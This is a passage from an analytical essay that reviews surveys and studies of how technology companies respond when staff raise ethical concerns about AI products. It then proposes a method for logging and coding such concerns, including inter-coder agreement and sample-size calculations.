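The three-quarters figure is the share of papers that report the complaint, not the share of concerns that companies neglect. A paper counts once whether all its participants complained about priorities or only one did. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and 28 used surveys. If two people complained in each of 75 out of 100 interview studies with 27 participants each, a review would find the complaint in 75% of the papers, although only 150 of the 2,700 people, fewer than 6%, had made it. The participants may also have been complaining about budgets in general rather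 than about how anyone answered an objection.

The count is still useful, because a complaint that appears in so many separate studies is unlikely to be limited to a few bad employers. But the studies' methods explain why nobody has a better number. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers question people while watching them work, and only two ran controlled experiments.

Deng and colleagues find other improvements since about 2023 besides the new specialist roles and more routine fairness testing. Some practitioners' performance targets now include documenting how they evaluate models. Companies increasingly build internal databases of failures that users report, and some invite users to help test a system before release. The researcher Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought that people had come to treat AI ethics as more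 important. Since the participants were the same, a change in who volunteered can't explain the result.

A change in who gets interviewed could explain some of the other improvements. As companies employ more responsible-AI specialists, researchers have more of them to interview, and specialists are the people most likely to describe an established procedure. The procedures presumably help engineers whose concerns fit them, but the review has no data on whether an engineer who objects to a whole product is more likely to get a direct answer than in 2019.

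The studies also cover some parts of the industry much better than others. Most are about predictive systems, such as models that score loan applicants, rather than generative AI. Only nine included participants from Asia. Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace of work may produce different habits.

*Responsible for Whom?*, a conference paper from August 2026, has a still larger sample but is even less relevant to how often companies give each response. It analyses the vocabulary of 85,480 papers posted on the preprint site arXiv between 2018 and 2025. Words such as "safety", "risk" and "transparency" became common much faster than words such as "race", "labor" and "power". "Fairness" and "bias" appeared almost exclusively alongside technical terms, and fewer than 4% of the papers dealt with race and gender.

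These preliminary findings fit the idea that researchers learn to discuss ethics in technical language, and some of those researchers later work at companies. But the findings are evidence only about research papers. A paper on measuring bias may be full of statistics because its subject is statistical, and its author may object to a product in quite different words. Word counts alone also can't establish the analysis's claim that the pattern comes from "naturalized consent" and not from industry pressure.

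### Surveys of workers and auditors

Surveys come closer because researchers can ask people what happened to them. *People, Power and Technology* (Miller and Coldicutt, 2019) reports a survey of UK technology workers that the polling company Ipsos MORI conducted for Doteveryone, a think tank that promoted responsible technology. BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, surveyed its members and reported the results in *AI brings new ethical challenges and the need for professional registration*. Olson and colleagues asked software practitioners what came of raising ethical issues. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed people who check AI systems for harms and faults in *Who Audits the Auditors?*.

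| Who answered | What the survey asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK technology workers who had reported a potentially harmful decision, from a sample of 1,010 (2019) | Whether they got a satisfactory resolution | 79% did; 93% of those in AI |
| UK computing professionals who had faced an ethical challenge, from a sample of 1,304 (2023) | How their organisation supported them in raising and managing it | 41% got no support; 35% got informal support |
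| 116 software practitioners who saw ethical issues in their employer's software (2024–2025) | How often telling senior colleagues their view influenced the final product | 27% said rarely or never |
| AI auditors, from a group of 56 (2022) | Whether they had recommended changes that nobody implemented | 80% had |

The surveys measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other, even though the first could be cited as evidence that companies listen and the last as evidence that they don't.

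The 2019 survey contains the best evidence that companies often deal with concerns well. Ipsos MORI asked 1,010 workers whether they had seen decisions at work, at any stage from a technology's design to its marketing, that they thought might harm people or society. Overall, 28% had, and among those in AI it was 59%. Of the 287 people who had seen such decisions, 51% had raised the matter with colleagues, 47% with a manager or the personnel department, and 29% with an outside body. Only 10% had done nothing.

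The survey also has an advantage over most interview studies because its sample included many people with no complaints. But an engineer's satisfaction with a resolution doesn't show whether the company answered the concern directly. An engineer who objects to a product might accept a fairness test as a resolution, even though the test didn't settle the objection. Another might get a carefully reasoned refusal and find it unsatisfactory.

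The 93% figure for AI is also hard to interpret. Among AI workers who had seen a potentially harmful decision, 27% left their company as a result. If 93% of those who reported a concern were satisfied with the outcome, dissatisfied reporters made up at most 7% of the group. So at least 20% of the group left even though they had either reported nothing or said they were satisfied with the outcome. Some may have left without reporting a concern, and others may have had more than one concern in mind.

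The AI group was also fairly small. Only 53 people in the whole survey had left a job over such a decision, so if 27% of the AI group had, it contained at most about 200 people. Senior managers and executives were more than twice as likely as junior staff to have seen such decisions, and they are better placed to get a problem fixed. The survey also predates ChatGPT by more than three years.

BCS reported worse results in August 2023. Of its 1,304 respondents, 19% had faced an ethical challenge at work in the past year and another 12% weren't sure. BCS's description of this as about a third of its members includes everyone who was unsure. One respondent wrote that the "message was received, understood....and ignored". Another said their employer took the concern to its customers and agreed on controls with them, so it both passed the concern on and addressed it directly.

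Among those who got no support, 13% reported threats of dismissal, disciplinary action or leaving their role. This is a small number of people, about 13 if only the 19% who had faced a challenge answered the question. Whether engineers got support also doesn't show how the company answered their concerns. A manager could listen sympathetically to an engineer and then say that legal had approved the product, which would be both informal support and deferral to compliance.

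Olson and colleagues found that 123 of 217 respondents saw at least some ethical issues in their employer's software. Of these, 75 felt their opinions on such issues were valued. Of the 121 who answered a question about intervening, 30 said they could rarely or never do so. When asked how often their views had influenced the final product, 24 of 116 said rarely and seven said never, so most thought speaking up had at least some effect. But adding an irrelevant test in response to an objection would count as influence, while explaining why the company disagreed would not.

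The average probably also depends on the mix of people in the sample. After a first round of recruitment, the researchers specifically sought women, people of colour and people from the Global South. The two largest groups in the final sample were white men from the Global North and Black women from the Global South. Black respondents were significantly more likely than white respondents to say that their feedback had influenced the product.

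### What the auditors' 80% means

The auditors' figure means that 80% of auditors had at least once experienced a company not implementing a recommendation, not that companies ignored 80% of recommendations.

The fact that 80% of auditors reported an ignored recommendation isn't enough to calculate how often companies ignore recommendations. The calculation also requires the number of recommendations the auditors made. Suppose every auditor had made 20 recommendations and companies ignored 8% of them at random. The chance that companies adopted all 20 of an auditor's recommendations would be 0.92²⁰, or about 19%, so about 81% of auditors would report an ignored recommendation. If each auditor had made only three recommendations, companies would have had to ignore about 42% of them to produce nearly the same result.

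In the same survey, 28 of 43 auditors (65%) had no commitment from the audited company to deal with problems by a set time, and 23 had no power to require changes before launch. Companies usually invite auditors in, so an employee with an unwelcome objection may have even less influence.

Of the survey's respondents, who included many researchers and advocates as well as auditors, 89% agreed that companies act on ethical AI issues only under public pressure. Since 86% thought that vendor and client should both be responsible for bias in third-party tools, few would have accepted a modular disclaimer from either. These answers are the opinions of people in the field, not observations of what companies do.

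### Recent surveys of AI staff

More recent surveys have been larger or closer to the leading AI companies, but none has yet measured how often companies give each response. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, which they believe makes it the largest such survey so far. They asked about researchers' attitudes to AI, which don't show how employers responded to their concerns.

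AI engineers interviewed for a University of Manchester study could readily name ethical risks in their work, and many described safeguards they wanted but couldn't introduce. The university's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) quotes the lead researcher, Alessia Vlasceanu, as saying that raising concerns in these organisations "costs you professionally". This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 figure of 93% satisfactory resolutions, but that figure covers only people who reported a concern, and the Manchester engineers may not have reported theirs. The Manchester team plans a larger survey, which might show how common these experiences are.

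The most relevant survey is by Coventry University and AIWI, a whistleblower support organisation. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers obstacles to speaking up, channels for doing so and how companies evaluate concerns. AIWI has promised a report, but no results seem to be public yet.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, invites developers and deployers to submit official responses. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), only five of 163 submissions met the core definition of such a response, and none seemed to come directly from a developer or deployer. This 3% doesn't measure how often companies answer complaints, because they could have responded in the press, in court or to the people affected. The incidents were also public harms, not objections from staff.

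### Selection bias in numbers

Surveys can have a milder version of the selection bias found in public cases. BCS, for example, has around 70,000 members and sent its questionnaire to all those in the UK, so probably only a few per cent replied. People whose concerns led to no action have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about ethics than people whose managers fixed the problem quickly.

Suppose engineers raise 1,000 concerns and 400 go unresolved. A survey records 40% of the unresolved concerns but only 10% of the resolved ones.

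| | Concerns raised | Concerns that reach the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved | 400 | 160 |
| Resolved | 600 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 220 |
| Share unresolved | 40% | 73% |

The survey finds that 73% of concerns went unresolved, when the true share is 40%. A larger survey would not correct this error. With ten times as many concerns, it would record 1,600 unresolved concerns out of 2,200, which is again 73%, and the larger sample would make the result look more trustworthy.

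If researchers knew that unresolved concerns were four times as likely to be reported in the survey, they could correct for this by dividing the 160 unresolved concerns by four. That gives 40 unresolved to 60 resolved, the true proportions. But they would need information about people who didn't answer, which they usually lack.

Selection can also make unresolved concerns look rarer than they are. People who lost their jobs after objecting may have left the industry, and others may have signed agreements that stop them from talking. Selection in either direction could have a large effect on the 2019 survey. If the 21% of people who didn't report a satisfactory resolution are counted as having unresolved concerns, and such people were four times as likely as the others to end up in the sample, the true share was about 6%. If they were a quarter as likely, it was about 52%. The fourfold difference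 is hypothetical, and Ipsos MORI's general sample was probably less biased than one recruited through an open invitation to discuss ethics.

### A log of every concern

To avoid this bias, researchers would have to start with the concerns instead of the people willing to discuss them. Several firms could agree to log every ethical concern staff raised over a year, including those a manager settled quickly.

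Each log entry should record the objection in the engineer's own words before anyone replies. If the marketing consultancy's log said only "bias check on segmentation model", nobody could tell that the contractor had asked whether to look for people heading into ruinous debt. The entry should also include the scope of the concern, the full reply, its date and who gave it.

Official channels would miss many concerns, because engineers may raise them only in corridors and private messages. Few may come up even in project meetings, as in the organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed. Researchers could check for concerns missing from the log by sitting in on a random sample of meetings and asking a random sample of engineers each month whether they had objected to anything. If they found 50 concerns this way and 20 were in the log, they could estimate that the log contained about 40% of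 all concerns.

They would also need rules for counting. Shane Jones raised essentially the same objection with his managers, a security desk, a responsible-AI address and an internal forum, which could easily be counted as four concerns. A petition with 250 signatures could count as one concern or as 250. The sensible choice is to treat each case as one concern and record how many times people raised it and how many people supported it. Otherwise a single popular petition could determine a firm's results.

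Coders would then read each reply and mark every pattern as present or absent. One reply can combine several patterns, so the percentages for the different responses could add up to more than 100. Coders would also need codes for direct answers, proper handoffs, refusals without reasons, delays, retaliation and silence.

A concern can get several replies over time, so the study should report both how many concerns ever received each type of response and how many received it last. Jones's concern would count under modular disclaimer, technical reframing and partial direct answer in the first measure, but only under partial direct answer in the second.

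Coders need material to practise on before they see confidential records. BCS's *Real Life Ethical Dilemmas* would be a good place to start. It is a collection of quotations from members who described their dilemmas anonymously in late 2018. It doesn't report how often each response occurs, but coders could use it to find out where they disagree.

### Checking that two coders agree

Two people should code every reply independently, since the line between a useful test and technical reframing is sometimes a matter of judgement. Suppose they code 200 replies for technical reframing, with these results:

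| | Coder B: present | Coder B: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: present | 45 | 15 |
| Coder A: absent | 15 | 125 |

They agree on 170 replies, or 85%. But two people who guessed would also agree quite often, so researchers use *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.85, and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect by chance. Each coder finds reframing in 60 of the 200 replies, or 30%. By chance, both would mark it present in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of replies and absent in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so *p*ₑ is 0.58. Kappa is then

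(0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.64

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the codes overlap, each one needs its own kappa.

An agreement score of 0.64 is respectable, but the remaining disagreement would still affect the estimate of how often reframing occurs. Both coders found reframing in 45 of the 200 replies (22.5%), and at least one found it in 75 (37.5%). A third coder could settle the disputed cases, but the researchers should publish this range as well as the final figure.

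Kappa can also be low for rare responses even when the coders nearly always agree. Suppose each coder finds retaliation in ten of the 200 replies, but only three of those replies are the same. They agree on 93% of all replies, yet kappa is only about 0.26, because most of that agreement is on replies that obviously contain no retaliation. A high kappa also doesn't prove that the coders are right. Both might code a fairness test as a direct answer because neither understood the engineer's objection.

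### Following up the outcome

Researchers can't classify some replies when the company gives them. "The lender's credit-risk team should look at this" could be the start of a proper handoff or a modular disclaimer, depending on whether anyone on that team takes up the concern. A manager who orders a fairness test may or may not return to the original question after getting the result.

The researchers should therefore follow up after three months and again after a year. They would ask whether someone with the authority to decide had made a decision, whether the product had changed, and whether the engineer considered the question answered. They would also have to trace engineers who had left, because following up only with current employees would miss many of the people with the worst outcomes.

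Studies need to code outcomes separately from responses. A company might deflect an engineer's objection to a product, then cancel the product six months later because it wasn't selling. The engineer would have got the desired outcome without getting an answer, and counting this as a direct answer would make the company look more responsive than it was.

### How many concerns and how many firms

Suppose the researchers expect about 30% of concerns to meet technical reframing and want their estimate to be within 5 percentage points of the true share, with 95% confidence. The standard formula for the number of concerns is

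*n* = *z*² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, *p* is the expected share and *d* is the margin of error. This gives

1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05² = 322.7

so they would need 323 concerns. Since nobody knows the real share, a cautious team might plan for 50%, which requires the largest sample, 385.

The formula assumes that the concerns are independent, but concerns in the same firm go to the same lawyers and often the same managers. If one reply in a firm is a deferral to compliance, the next is more likely to be one too. Statisticians measure this similarity with a within-firm correlation, written ρ, and multiply the sample size by a *design effect*:

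1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of concerns per firm. With ten concerns from each firm and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The researchers would then need 322.7 × 1.9 = 613.1, or 614 concerns after rounding up. At ten per firm, that means 62 firms.

Collecting more concerns does little to make up for sampling fewer firms. A thousand concerns from five firms, 200 from each, would have a design effect of 20.9, so they would give only about as much precision as 48 independent concerns. The margin of error would be about 13 points instead of 5. With this correlation, no number of concerns from 32 or fewer firms would achieve the 5-point margin.

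A study of five firms could still be useful as a description of those firms. Logging every concern raised there would eliminate sampling error, although gaps in the log and disagreements between coders would remain. It could also replace the assumed correlation of 0.1 with an estimate from data. Its results wouldn't establish how often companies in general deflect concerns, especially since firms that volunteered would probably handle them better than most.

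### Access and confidentiality

Finding 62 willing firms would be much harder than doing the calculations. Companies may worry that a record of objections and weak replies would help anyone who sued them. Several people whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues interviewed said that similar worries already lead companies to avoid auditing their AI systems. An internal audit lead at a social media company described the reasoning as "we're going to find a problem, then we're gonna have to fix it".

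The leading AI companies have been reluctant to disclose even much less than this. In 2025, a coalition asked them to publish their internal whistleblowing policies and reports on how well their whistleblowing systems worked and what came of the concerns raised through them. *Call on AI companies: publish your whistleblowing policies* noted that five of the six companies it addressed didn't publish even the policies. Some companies were supportive of AIWI, which ran the campaign, but one responded with a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

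In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a revised Raising Concerns Policy, which covers concerns about AI safety, the law and company policies. Researchers could use such a policy to identify which channels to log, but they would need the records to know what replies people got. The reporting channels that SB 53 and the EU whistleblower directive require should produce dated replies, which would make them convenient to study. But they would skew the results, because the people who use them have to present their concerns as the kind those laws cover.

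Engineers have more to lose from a leak than companies do, and removing their names may not protect them. The virtual reality developer who asked for more skin colours was the only woman of colour on her team, so any colleague would recognise her from the request. An independent university could hold the original records, give coders edited versions, and publish only results that pool several firms. But heavy editing makes coding less accurate. If it removes the engineer's objection, coders can't tell whether "Legal has approved it" was a direct answer to someone who thought the product was illegal or deferral to compliance in reply to someone who thought it was morally wrong.

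Company lawyers would probably also withhold legal advice as privileged. The missing replies would then be mostly legal ones, and the study would undercount deferral to compliance. As a compromise, the company could keep the advice private but log the question the lawyers considered and what the manager told the engineer afterwards.

Researchers can run an anonymous survey without a company's permission, but they then have to verify that respondents work there. AIWI relies partly on how it recruits people and partly on questions that only insiders should be able to answer. It promises "no metadata collection" in its invitation but also says there that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. AIWI may simply be distinguishing identifying from non-identifying data, but an engineer who fears losing their job could reasonably hesitate to take part.

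Managers are also likely to reply more carefully if they know that researchers will read their replies. The researchers could estimate this effect by comparing the log with emails from the year before, if the firm and the people who wrote the emails agreed.

A polling company could get a rougher estimate without any firm's cooperation by adding a question to a general survey of technology workers: "Think of the last time you told your employer that a product might wrong or harm people. What did they say?" Respondents could tick several replies, described in plain words. The question asks about the last occasion because people asked for any example would tend to choose the worst. In the 2019 survey, 28% of workers had seen a potentially harmful decision and 47% of those had taken it to a manager or the personnel department, which is about 13% of the sample. At that rate, the company would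 need to survey about 2,500 workers to find 323 who had raised a concern. It would get only the workers' accounts, but most of them would work for different employers. Ipsos MORI surveyed its 1,010 workers in ten days.
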